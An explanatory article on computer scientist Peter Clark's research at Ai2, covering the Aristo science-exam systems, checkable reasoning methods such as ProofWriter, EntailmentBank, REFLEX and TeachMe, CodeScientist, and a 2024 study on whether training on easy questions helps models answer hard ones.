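# Peter Clark: checkable machine reasoning and training on easy questions for hard tasks

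## Who is Peter Clark, and what has he worked on?

Peter Clark is a computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since 1985. He is a founding member of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, and has been its interim chief executive since March 2026. For most of his time there he has led Aristo, a project that began by trying to build a program that could pass school science exams. Nearly all his work is on programs that answer questions by reasoning from knowledge, and a good part of it concerns whether a person can follow and correct that reasoning. In 2024 he also published an experiment with Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and Sarah Wiegreffe on whether models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones. Both lines of work are relevant to how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily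 check.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task, such as exam questions with their correct answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. They keep some of the questions out of training so that a system cannot simply memorize them. Fine-tuning and benchmarks both depend on someone knowing the right answers. Almost any adult knows them for third-grade science, but very few people may be able to judge a long proof or the design of a new experiment, and checking such work can take nearly as much skill as doing it. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model a correct training signal on tasks where people struggle to tell whether its output is right.

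Clark earned a physics degree at Oxford and a master's in knowledge-based systems at Edinburgh, then joined the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1985. His doctorate (Strathclyde, 1991) was on a model of argument in which a user and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, argue through a problem together. According to his résumé, the theory was used in a commercial program that helped geologists look for oil from 1989 to 1994. After three years in Canada, he worked with Bruce Porter at the University of Texas at Austin on building descriptions of complex concepts from reusable parts. He then spent fourteen years at Boeing's research arm and three at Vulcan, Paul Allen's company, where he helped plan and staff Ai2. He has been at Ai2 since 2013.

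### Rules learned from examples, rules written by hand

Clark's best-known work from his Glasgow years is CN2. Expert systems needed rules, and interviewing experts to get them was slow, so *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) presented a way to learn the rules from past cases.

In an invented example, CN2 has records of the cloud cover and temperature on twenty days, nine wet and eleven dry. It starts from an empty condition, which covers all twenty days, and tries every test it could add. "Cloudy = yes" covers ten days, seven of them wet. CN2 measures how mixed that group is by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the covered days in class i. Entropy is 0 for a group of one class and 1 for an even split between two classes; here it is 0.88. CN2 then adds a second test to the best conditions found so far. "Cloudy = yes and temperature > 60" covers six days,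 all wet, so the entropy drops to 0.

Six wet days out of six might still be luck. CN2 therefore compares the observed counts fᵢ with the counts eᵢ that six days drawn at random would give on average (2.7 wet, 3.3 dry), using the statistic 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ). The result is 9.6, above the 99% significance threshold of 6.6. So CN2 adds the rule "if cloudy and above 60, then wet" to its list, sets those six days aside and searches again on the other fourteen. When no further condition passes the test, it ends the list with a default rule that predicts the most common class, here dry. To classify a new day, the program goes down the list and uses the first rule that fits.

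Clark and Niblett deliberately let the rules make mistakes on the training cases, because a list that fits noisy records perfectly grows long and they wanted rules short enough for an expert to validate. On records of patients with suspected cancer from an oncology institute in Ljubljana, CN2 at its strictest setting classified 82% of new cases correctly with about eight rules of one or two tests each. Their reconstruction of an older rule learner used 76 tests to reach 76%. On the recurrence of breast cancer, where the records had no pattern to find, CN2 reached 71%, the same as predicting the most common outcome for everybody. Clark and Niblett also conceded that an ordered list is harder to read, since the meaning of each rule depends on all the rules above it.

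CN2's rules classify cases but don't explain things like why a melting solid behaves as it does. To answer questions of that kind, Clark spent the 2000s working with knowledge that people write down themselves. From 2002 he ran Boeing's part of Project Halo, Vulcan's attempt to build what Paul Allen called a "Digital Aristotle", a store of scientific knowledge that could answer questions. His team worked with the research institute SRI and the University of Texas to develop a system called AURA. Scientists entered knowledge into AURA through graphical tools, and users asked questions in a simplified English that the program could translate into formal terms. The Knowledge Machine, a reasoning engine Clark developed, represented the knowledge and derived answers from it.

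People can check a derivation of this sort because somebody has stated every fact it uses. But it fails if a needed fact is missing or if the program cannot translate the user's wording. Clark later built a component that suggested similar questions AURA could answer whenever it could not handle the user's own, and he calls this component critical to the system's 2011 trials with students.

The bigger problem was the labour of encoding knowledge by hand. Clark told the technology site GeekWire (Bishop, 2016) that Apple's assistant Siri did well on restaurants because somebody had painstakingly written out a model of eating at one. The model specified that a meal needs a reservation, which has a time and is made beforehand. He said that general intelligence would need hundreds or thousands of such models, and nobody had a general way for a computer to acquire them automatically. In the same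 year, Clark and Etzioni (2016) wrote in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* that attempts to hand-code the knowledge needed for school tests had so far been unsuccessful.

### The school exams

Oren Etzioni was Ai2's founding chief executive, and in that article he and Clark argued for using school tests to measure progress in AI. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, gives only a pass or a fail, while school exams give a score, range from easy to hard, and allow direct comparison with children. School exams are also at least partly resistant to the simplest tricks. One fourth-grade question asks which surface would suit a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. A program that relies on which words often occur together has trouble with this question, because "sand" occurs with "surface" and "grass" with "race". Answering reliably requires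 knowing that skating needs a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed. In *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People* (2016), he argued that exam writers test what is hard for people, and so leave out much that is easy for people but hard for machines. For example, exams don't ask whether you can still see the moon with your eyes shut. Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test such knowledge indirectly. A question about two plants, one near a sunny window and one in a dark room, relies on knowing that a plant put near a window is then near the window. This reply has some force, but a program might answer the plant question correctly without that knowledge, so a good score doesn't show that the program has it. Davis's point became relevant again when Clark's team later tested its own system.

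At the time of the article, Aristo scored 75% on fourth-grade questions from the New York Regents state exams, 63% on eighth-grade questions and 41% on twelfth-grade ones. To see what others could do, Ai2 ran a public contest on the competition site Kaggle from October 2015 to February 2016. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes the results. The organizers gave 780 teams 2,500 eighth-grade questions to train on. They hid 2,583 real test questions among more than 18,000 artificial ones so that nobody could answer the set by hand. Guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, reached 59.31% and estimated that text search alone accounted for scores up to 55%. All three prizewinners thought that reaching 80% or more would require deeper reasoning about meaning.

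If search could achieve most of the winning score, then exam scores mainly rewarded better search. Clark responded with a new benchmark, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from grades 3 to 9 and ran two simple programs on them. One looked for a sentence on the web that matched the question together with an answer option. The other picked the option whose words most often occur near the words of the question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 the Easy Set. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is in the Easy Set because many sentences on the web link barometers to air pressure. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is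 in the Challenge Set because no web page states the correct answer, that luster can be determined by looking, and "mineral" often occurs near "hardness", a wrong option. Neural systems that led the field on other benchmarks did not significantly outperform chance on the Challenge Set.

"Easy" and "Challenge" here describe how two search programs did on the questions, and are a poor guide to how hard children would find them. Eighth-grade questions make up 41% of each set, and the shares for other grades are almost as close. Researchers studying what is easy or hard for people have to use the grade labels or some other measure, as Clark and his co-authors did in 2024.

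The breakthrough on the exams came the next year, when Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that Aristo answered 91.6% of the Grade 8 test questions correctly. GeekWire gave its Grade 12 score as 83.5%. The Grade 8 test set had only 119 questions, but Aristo also averaged 93.3% on exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not used to build the system.

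Both scores exclude questions that have diagrams or ask for written answers. Multiple-choice questions without diagrams make up only about a quarter of the Grade 8 exam, so some headlines considerably overstated the result by calling it "passing eighth-grade science".

Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, some of them descendants of the search and word-association methods that had defined ARC. Most of the gain came from two new programs built on the language models BERT (released by Google in 2018) and RoBERTa (released by Facebook in 2019). For each answer option, these programs retrieved relevant sentences from a collection of text and passed them to the model along with the question and the option. The model scored each option, and the program chose the one with the highest score. The team had fine-tuned the models first on general reading-comprehension questions and then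 on science questions. The Kaggle winners had expected the final improvements to require explicit reasoning with scientific knowledge, but they came first from models trained to fill in missing words.

It is harder to say whether the models were reasoning. Clark and his colleagues wrote that they made no claim that Aristo answered questions as a person would, but they did find signs that it was doing more than matching. One question from the Kaggle days asks how a city could encourage people to save energy, and Aristo correctly chose cheaper bus and subway fares. When the team changed the options so that one raised fares and another raised the price of gasoline, it switched to the gasoline option. It scored 94% on made-up questions containing "not" without special training, but only 6% on simple counting, which is worse than guessing and the sort of gap Davis had predicted. It also missed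 a question on how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, choosing 365 days instead of the correct option, "30 days", even though it had retrieved several sentences giving 27.3 days.

The team examined thirty of Aristo's failures and found that in 57% of them, none of the retrieved sentences supported the right answer. They could see which sentences Aristo had retrieved, but not what the model did with them. They described the way it uses background knowledge as "more complex and less interpretable" than reading and applying it. Aristo covered far more than the Knowledge Machine, but it gave a score for each option, whereas the Knowledge Machine had worked from stated facts.

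Clark's résumé dates the 90% result to 2018, apparently by mistake. Cosmic Log's *AI system finally passes 8th-grade science test* (2019) covered the announcement on September 4, 2019, and the system used RoBERTa, which did not exist in 2018. In its newsletter that month, AI2 (2019) called the result the conclusion of the exam effort and said the team would turn to machine reasoning. RuleTaker, a language model trained to draw conclusions from rules in plain English, followed in 2020. More recently, Clark has co-led work on AI agents for scientific discovery.

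The effort that produced ARC has ended, but developers of smaller models still use the test. For example, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes the Challenge Set in English and in a machine translation into Italian. OpenAI reported 96.3% on the Challenge Set for GPT-4 in 2023, so the test no longer separates the strongest systems. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) introduced a version without answer options, so that a system has to produce the answer itself. Clark also helped build OpenBookQA (questions that combine a given science fact with common knowledge), QASC (questions that need two facts joined together), ProPara (descriptions of processes, in which a system tracks what changes and where things move) and QuaRTz (questions on how more of one quantity affects another).

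### Running Ai2, and his public views

Clark first became interim chief executive when Etzioni left in 2022, and served until Ali Farhadi took over in July 2023. He traces the start of OLMo, Ai2's family of language models, to that term. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data and code as well as the finished models. Farhadi left in March 2026. According to GeekWire, the board chair, Bill Hilf, said Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, which a nonprofit can hardly pay for. Hilf also said the board would look for a permanent successor while Clark filled in. Ai2 still called Clark its interim chief executive on August 5, 2026. The headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* include a May conversation with him about the institute's future, but mention no successor through November.

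Clark's fullest public comments on where AI is heading come from the 2016 interview with Bishop. He complained of "scare-mongering" about evil robots taking over and said that machines could do only fairly basic pattern recognition. He added that such stories ignore benefits like safer driving and medical discoveries. Asked which film came closest to the future, he named *Her*, but thought its nearly human-level intelligence was a long way off, "maybe in hundreds of years time." The field soon moved past his description of pattern recognition, and three years later he and his Aristo colleagues wrote that language models went significantly beyond pattern matching. Apart from the interview, Clark seems to have made no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI.

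When Ai2 (2026) extended its partnership with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it quoted Clark as saying that developing models completely in the open is "core to how we work". For him that means publishing everything that leads up to a model, so that others can study it and build on it. Two weeks earlier, Ai2 had published a longer case for the same policy. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should rest on evidence outsiders can examine rather than on a developer's assurances. It is signed by Ai2 and names no individual author, so it represents the institute's position under Clark's leadership rather than a statement of his own.

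## How do his systems show their reasoning so that people can check it?

Open training data and code, like OLMo's, don't show why a model gave a particular answer. A right answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a model outputs that a whale is not a fish because whales are too big. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would wrongly rule out the whale shark, which is a fish. If the model's stated reason is instead that whales are mammals, the reason is good, but the model may have reached its answer some other way and added the reason afterwards. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Anyone who wants to correct a system needs faithful explanations, because fixing a reason that played no part in the answer won't change the answer.

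Since 2020, Clark and his colleagues at Ai2 have built systems meant to explain their answers faithfully. In most of them, a program builds the answer from written steps, so the steps a person reads are the ones that produced the answer.

### Rules written in English

RuleTaker, which Clark led, tested whether a language model could draw conclusions from stated rules. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) gave a model a short list of facts and rules in English, then a statement to judge true or false. One list includes the fact that Bob is big and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". Bob is therefore rough, and so green, which makes the statement "Bob is green" true. The statement has a depth of 2 because its proof applies two rules in a row. Any statement that does not follow from the list counts as false.

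A program wrote the questions by generating random facts and rules in formal logic, working out everything that follows from them, and turning the result into English with templates. The test used different lists of facts and rules from those in training, so the model could not just remember the answers. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, one of the models behind Aristo's exam results, on questions of depth 3 or less. The fine-tuned model scored 98.8% at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5. A model trained only up to depth 2 scored 43.4% and 37.2% on the same questions, so success on long chains depended on seeing fairly long ones in training.

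High scores like these could still come from shortcuts, so the team deleted sentences from the lists one at a time. If the proof of a true statement needs the deleted sentence, the statement no longer follows and the model should change its answer to "false". It did so only 81% of the time, whereas a formal theorem prover always would. Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was reasoning, and claimed only that it could reliably imitate a formal reasoner's answers.

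RuleTaker outputs only "true" or "false", while its successor, ProofWriter, also writes out the proof. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), led by Ai2 researcher Oyvind Tafjord, compares two ways of generating the proof. In the first, the model writes the answer and the whole proof in one go. In the second, the model writes a single conclusion that follows from one rule, and the program adds it to the list of facts. This repeats until the model finds no new conclusions. The program then looks for the statement being tested among the conclusions and assembles the proof from the steps that led to it.

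The step-by-step model did better on proofs longer than any in training. After training up to depth 3, the one-go model answered 93.7% of depth-5 questions correctly in a version of the test that also allows the answer "unknown", but it gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. Most of its right answers therefore came with a wrong proof. The step-by-step model got 98.8% of the answers and 86.4% of the proofs right.

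A step-by-step proof is faithful in the limited sense that the program took each step shown, but nobody can see how the network chose those steps. The method is also wasteful because it derives everything it can before using the question.

### Entailment trees

RuleTaker and ProofWriter were given every fact they needed, but school science questions don't include the relevant facts. Bhavana Dalvi and Peter Jansen led a project to show how facts about the world lead to the answers. Their 2021 paper with colleagues, *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, presented EntailmentBank, which contains 1,840 entailment trees for questions from ARC. An entailment tree explains an answer by combining stated facts, step by step, into intermediate conclusions and then the answer. Three trained students built the trees, which have 3.2 steps on average and took about 20 minutes each.

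The team also trained a model on these trees and tried it on everyday questions. One asks whether cheese will melt in the fridge, with the answer "no, because it will be too cold". The model's tree has three main steps:

1. Something put in a cold place stays cold, and a refrigerator is used for cooling things. So something put in a refrigerator stays cold.
2. The cheese is in the fridge. So the cheese stays cold.
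3. Cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures. So the cheese won't melt.

A reader can check each step separately and identify exactly where one is weak. Here the first fact relies on the unstated assumption that the cheese started cold.

Writing such trees was hard for the models of 2021. When the team supplied exactly the facts a tree needed, 35.3% of the model's trees matched the human-made one in every respect. This fell to 25.6% with irrelevant facts mixed in, and to 2.9% when the system had to find the facts in a large collection. These figures somewhat understate the model's ability, because the same facts can often form more than one valid tree. People accepted 58% of a sample of 50 trees from the easiest version of the task. In one of the glaring failures, the model was supposed to explain why the answer was "no" to a question on whether one can see somebody in a dark room. It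 combined "a person is in a dark room" with the fact that another person was looking in, and concluded that the second could see the first.

EntailmentBank's models receive the answer and then build a tree of facts to support it. Even a perfect tree is only a plausible justification, because it played no part in choosing the answer. The next system, *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), makes the answer depend on the tree. For each possible answer, a model writes a set of facts that would imply it. The program then has the same model check whether each fact is true and whether the facts imply the answer. It rejects any that fail these checks and picks the answer with the best-scoring explanation. Users judged that more than 70% of the explanations clearly showed how the answer followed from the facts.

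### Removing contradictions

Ai2's later systems count a statement as one of a model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. By this standard, models often contradict themselves. Nora Kassner, then at Ai2 and LMU Munich, led an attempt to find and repair these contradictions. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Which animal gives live birth?", with the options giraffe and spider. When asked about each animal separately, the model answers "yes" for both, with higher confidence for the spider.

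Their system, REFLEX, first builds a graph of the model's beliefs. It prompts the model for reasons why each answer option might be true, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal", and checks whether the model accepts each reason and each inference, and with what confidence. It then prompts for reasons for those reasons, down to a fixed depth. REFLEX also adds the opposite of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true, and another rule that only one option should be correct. The graphs average more than 350 statements per question.

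A program called a constraint solver then looks for the cheapest way to remove the contradictions. Changing a belief costs as much as the model's confidence in it, *c*ₛ, and breaking a rule costs the strength of the rule, *c*ᵣ. The solver minimizes the total:

Σ *c*ₛ (over changed beliefs) + Σ *c*ᵣ (over broken rules)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model labels three statements as true: giraffes give live birth (0.8), spiders give live birth (0.9), and spiders do not give live birth (0.7). The penalty is 1.0 for labeling both a statement and its opposite true, 0.5 for labeling two answer options true, and 0.9 for labeling the giraffe statement false while still labeling the facts about mammals true.

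| Beliefs the solver changes | Cost of changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Spiders do not give live birth" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "Spiders give live birth" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "Giraffes give live birth" and "Spiders do not give live birth" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The repair with the lowest penalty is to drop the belief that spiders give live birth, even though the model assigned it a higher confidence than it assigned the right answer. REFLEX then takes its answer, giraffe, from the repaired graph.

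To measure consistency, the team counted how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the premises. REFLEX raised this rate from between 86% and 88% to about 96% on three sets of questions, which made the answers easier to explain. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on EntailmentBank's questions, from 74.0% to 75.0% on OpenBookQA and from 80.2% to 80.0% on QuaRTz.

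One reason is that a set of false beliefs can be consistent. The model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct answer to fit them. Some of the model's inferences were also bad. From the claims that some people don't mind keeping still for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement, it inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

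Kassner and colleagues call the explanations faithful because the repaired graph determines the system's answer. They make no claim about how the system's language model arrives at each "yes" or "no", and they did not study whether users understand or trust the graphs. A user could hardly check 350 statements for every question, so in practice they would read only the part of the graph that supports the answer.

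The forerunner of REFLEX, *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), was also Kassner's work. It combined a store of a model's answers with a solver, but people had to supply the rules that linked the answers. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, helped pay for REFLEX and for TeachMe, a system that lets users correct a model's beliefs.

### Corrections from users

Dalvi, who also publishes as Bhavana Dalvi Mishra, led TeachMe, which shows the user an Entailer explanation and lets them mark a fact as false or add a missing one. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, on the grounds that pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, but its new explanation reveals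 a second mistake, the claim that magnets attract copper. Once the user rejects that too, the answer changes to no.

TeachMe stores both corrections as plain sentences and leaves the model unchanged. For each new question, it searches the store for up to five sentences that share words with the question. It adds them to the model's input and makes the model try explanations that begin with each one. When the user next asks about a copper pan, TeachMe finds the sentence about magnets and copper and gets the answer right.

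The team first simulated a user who supplied a key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Both scores were within about one percentage point of what TeachMe achieved when given the key facts for every training question. Eight real users, all from Ai2, then corrected it on five questions, taking 19 minutes on average. Its score on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. The gain was large, but the test was small and favourable because the researchers had picked topics on which TeachMe did badly, and the new questions relied on the same five key facts as the corrected ones.

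To check why answers had improved, the team also examined 50 that had changed from wrong to right after the simulated teaching. About a quarter came with incoherent explanations built on irrelevant facts. A user's correction could also make a later answer wrong. One user had taught TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. TeachMe later retrieved this fact for a question about which animal uses gills, and its answer changed from salmon to penguins.

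TeachMe depends on a user who knows the right answer and can spot the false fact. Even the penny lesson isn't always true, since British pennies made since 1992 are copper-plated steel and do stick to magnets. *MemPrompt* (2022), led by Aman Madaan and Niket Tandon, requires less knowledge from the user. GPT-3 gives its interpretation of each question along with its answer. If someone asks for a word similar to "good" and the model offers a word that sounds like it, the user can explain that they wanted a similar meaning, without knowing a synonym themselves. The system stores the clarification and adds it to similar questions later. With simulated users, the share of vocabulary questions that GPT-3 interpreted as intended rose from 37% to 98%. This method corrects misunderstandings, but it doesn't help a user notice a wrong answer to a question that the model interpreted correctly.

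### Criticism from the model itself

A model that could find its own mistakes would need less help from people. Madaan also led the best-known test of this idea from Clark's circle, and Sarah Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote work with Clark on easy training data, took part. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, then criticizes and revises it for up to four rounds, with no further training. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Many of the largest gains came on tasks like writing a more engaging reply, where people or GPT-4 judged which version was better.

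On maths problems, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. The models rarely detected their own errors. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was "everything looks good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the models could correct some of them, and the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Later studies found the same weakness more widely. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Training can help. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024), models rewarded for getting a second attempt right became better at fixing their own mistakes in maths and programming. The rewards relied on problems whose answers somebody could already check, so the models still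 needed outside feedback, but during training instead of during use.

### Experiments that a program runs

The same problem is harder in Clark's recent work on scientific discovery, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Peter Jansen led the development of CodeScientist, a system that proposes experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried the system on research about AI agents in simulated environments, such as text games. It generated about 2,000 ideas from recent papers, and an expert chose 50 of them. The system attempted each one five times, and 41% of the 250 attempts ran to completion. Each attempt took about two hours and cost about $4 on average.

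CodeScientist reported 19 findings. Three outside researchers read its papers, and a majority judged 13 findings sound and at least slightly new. One of CodeScientist's authors then read the code and logs and repeated the experiments with more data. This second check eliminated 7 of the 13. Three of the effects disappeared in the larger experiments, and others failed because of faults such as too simple a test or too weak a comparison.

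A written report may not reveal faults in the code behind it. One rejected paper claimed that an agent did better if it built a map of facts about its surroundings and verified the map before using it. Two of the three reviewers considered the study sound. The code did build the map, but the agent never used it and picked its actions at random. Jansen and colleagues note that such faults are hard to find because they may lie in just a few lines of a long program, and that reviewers of scientific papers are often not required to examine the code.

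The six findings that survived are modest, and the team calls them "candidate discoveries" because errors may remain. One is that a language model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it has correctly predicted what will happen in a simulated environment. If this holds more generally, it is a problem for methods like REFLEX, which use a model's confidence to decide which beliefs to give up.

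People chose the papers, prepared code for the system to reuse, selected the ideas, commented on each idea and checked the results. In an early trial on 100 ideas without human help, only two findings passed the team's own review. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current models would probably complete more of the experiments. They would also produce more reports for people to check, and reviewing the code was already the most laborious part of checking.

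## Can a model trained on easy questions answer hard ones?

TeachMe and CodeScientist both rely on people who can spot mistakes, so neither helps with a task that nobody available can judge. In 2023, Clark helped test another approach, in which people label only the questions they can answer and the model learns from those before trying the harder ones.

Peter Hase was then an intern at Ai2. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he recalled that he, Wiegreffe and Clark had been reading work on extracting a model's knowledge without any labels. They thought this made the problem harder than necessary, since labeled data for easier questions is plentiful.

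In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard questions after being fitted only to easy ones. They took questions with known answers, sorted them by difficulty and pretended that nobody could label the hard ones. They then fitted a model to easy questions, tested it on hard ones, and compared its score with the same model's scores after seeing hard questions and after seeing no examples.

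### The questions and the models

The team used four question datasets. ARC has school science questions, and the team merged its Easy and Challenge sets. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, from which the team took high school and college questions in maths, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that require combining several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" GSM8k has school maths word problems, for which the model has to produce the number itself. ARC and MMLU mostly test knowledge, while StrategyQA and GSM8k depend more on multi-step reasoning.

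A hardness measure is a rule for ranking questions by difficulty. Six of the team's measures reflect difficulty for people:

- school grade
- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the kind of thinking required, on a scale from remembering to evaluating
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps

The seventh measure, minimum description length, reflects how hard a question is for models. It is high when four smaller models assign a low probability to the right answer, on average, as they train on more examples. The smaller models stand in for people who can't label the questions they want a stronger model to answer. No dataset had the information for all seven measures.

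The measures of difficulty are only weakly correlated with one another. On ARC, the model-based measure had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any of the human ones. School grade and expert rating are almost unrelated by design, because an eighth-grade exam needs both easy and hard questions to rank eighth graders. Still, accuracy fell as questions got harder on every measure except answer length in MMLU, so most of them seem to reflect real differences in difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) later used the scores of thousands of models to rank questions and found that human ratings were a poor guide to which questions are hard for models.

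The team used the examples in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe also leaves the model unchanged. The team ran each question through the model with each answer option in turn and recorded a list of numbers, *z*, from inside the network. The probe learns a list of weights, *w*, one for each number, and picks the option with the highest score *w*ᵀ*z*. The third method, QLoRA, is a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

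Probes and QLoRA used 160 training examples each. The team wanted more, but MMLU had only 603 college questions in these subjects, and they needed most of them for testing. They ran each experiment five times with different random training examples. Most of the results come from Llama-2-70b, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The team also tried versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a chat version, and two models from other companies, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B.

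### How much of the gain do easy examples deliver?

The main result is a ratio that the team calls the Supervision Gap Recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after fitting to easy or hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy with no examples. The ratio is 0% if easy examples are no better than none, and 100% if they are as good as hard ones.

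In a talk on the paper, Hase and colleagues illustrated the SGR with eighth-grade ARC questions. Llama-2-70b scored 83.1% with no examples, 89.7% with examples from grades 3 to 5, and 89.9% with examples from grade 8. The easy examples added 6.6 points and the hard ones 6.8, so the SGR is 6.6 / 6.8, or 97%.

The SGR becomes unstable when hard examples raise the score only slightly, because its denominator is then close to zero. On college MMLU questions, the smallest Llama-2 scored 31.2% with no examples, 35.8% with easy ones and 35.4% with hard ones, for an SGR of 109%. The middle-sized model scored 38.0%, 39.2% and 39.6%, for an SGR of 75%. For both models, the easy and hard scores differ by only 0.4 points, or two or three questions out of 603. If the middle-sized model had scored 40.0% with hard examples, its SGR would have been 60%.

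Absolute accuracies are therefore useful alongside the ratio. The table gives the main results, for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt. The SGR values come from repeatedly resampling the data, so they can differ slightly from the ratio of the averages.

| Dataset and hardness measure | Easy | Hard | Accuracy on hard questions, easy examples | Accuracy on hard questions, hard examples | SGR, with 95% margin |
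|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 89.7% | 89.9% | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | 1–2 | 4–5 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU, education level | High school | College | 53.5% | 53.6% | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 66.2% | 68.3% | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k, steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 23.7% | 28.2% | 79% ± 60 |

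The paper's claim that easy examples recover 70–100% of the gap comes from these figures. On ARC and MMLU, easy and hard examples work almost equally well. The evidence is weaker on the two datasets that need several steps, partly because they had only 427 and 333 hard test questions. Hase and colleagues describe all six results as statistically significant, but they tested only whether easy examples beat no examples, and the StrategyQA result misses the usual threshold even for that (p = 0.079).

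The GSM8k figure also makes easy examples look more effective than they are. Llama-2-70b solved only about 5% of the problems without examples, so any decent set of worked solutions produces a large gain. Replacing hard examples with easy ones lowered accuracy from 28.2% to 23.7%, a loss of about a sixth of the correct answers, yet the SGR was still 79%. With QLoRA, the SGR dropped to 50%.

Some of the appendix results fall outside the 70–100% range. Linear probes recovered 69% on MMLU and 61% on StrategyQA. When the team ranked StrategyQA questions by length, accuracy on the longest ones was 60.7% with no examples, 64.2% with easy examples and 68.8% with hard ones, so easy examples recovered only 43% of the gain from hard ones. When they ranked the questions by the smaller models' confidence, accuracy was 83.6% with hard examples and 66.6% with easy ones, a gap of 17 points. Easy examples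 still recovered 70% of the gain, because accuracy with no examples was just 26.9%. That is far below chance for yes/no questions, since this measure selects questions that models tend to get wrong.

Model size made no clear difference. The SGR on MMLU was 109%, 75% and 97% from the smallest Llama-2 model to the largest, but the results were too noisy to show anything except a large trend. In the first version of the paper, Hase and colleagues took this to show that scalable oversight does not get harder as models grow. The published version claims only that easy examples remain effective.

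### From third grade to college

High school and college are not far apart, so the team also tried much easier examples on the college questions. These are the accuracies with ten examples in the prompt:

| Examples | Llama-2-70b | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| 3rd grade | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| 8th grade | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| High school | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| College | 53.6% | 55.2% |

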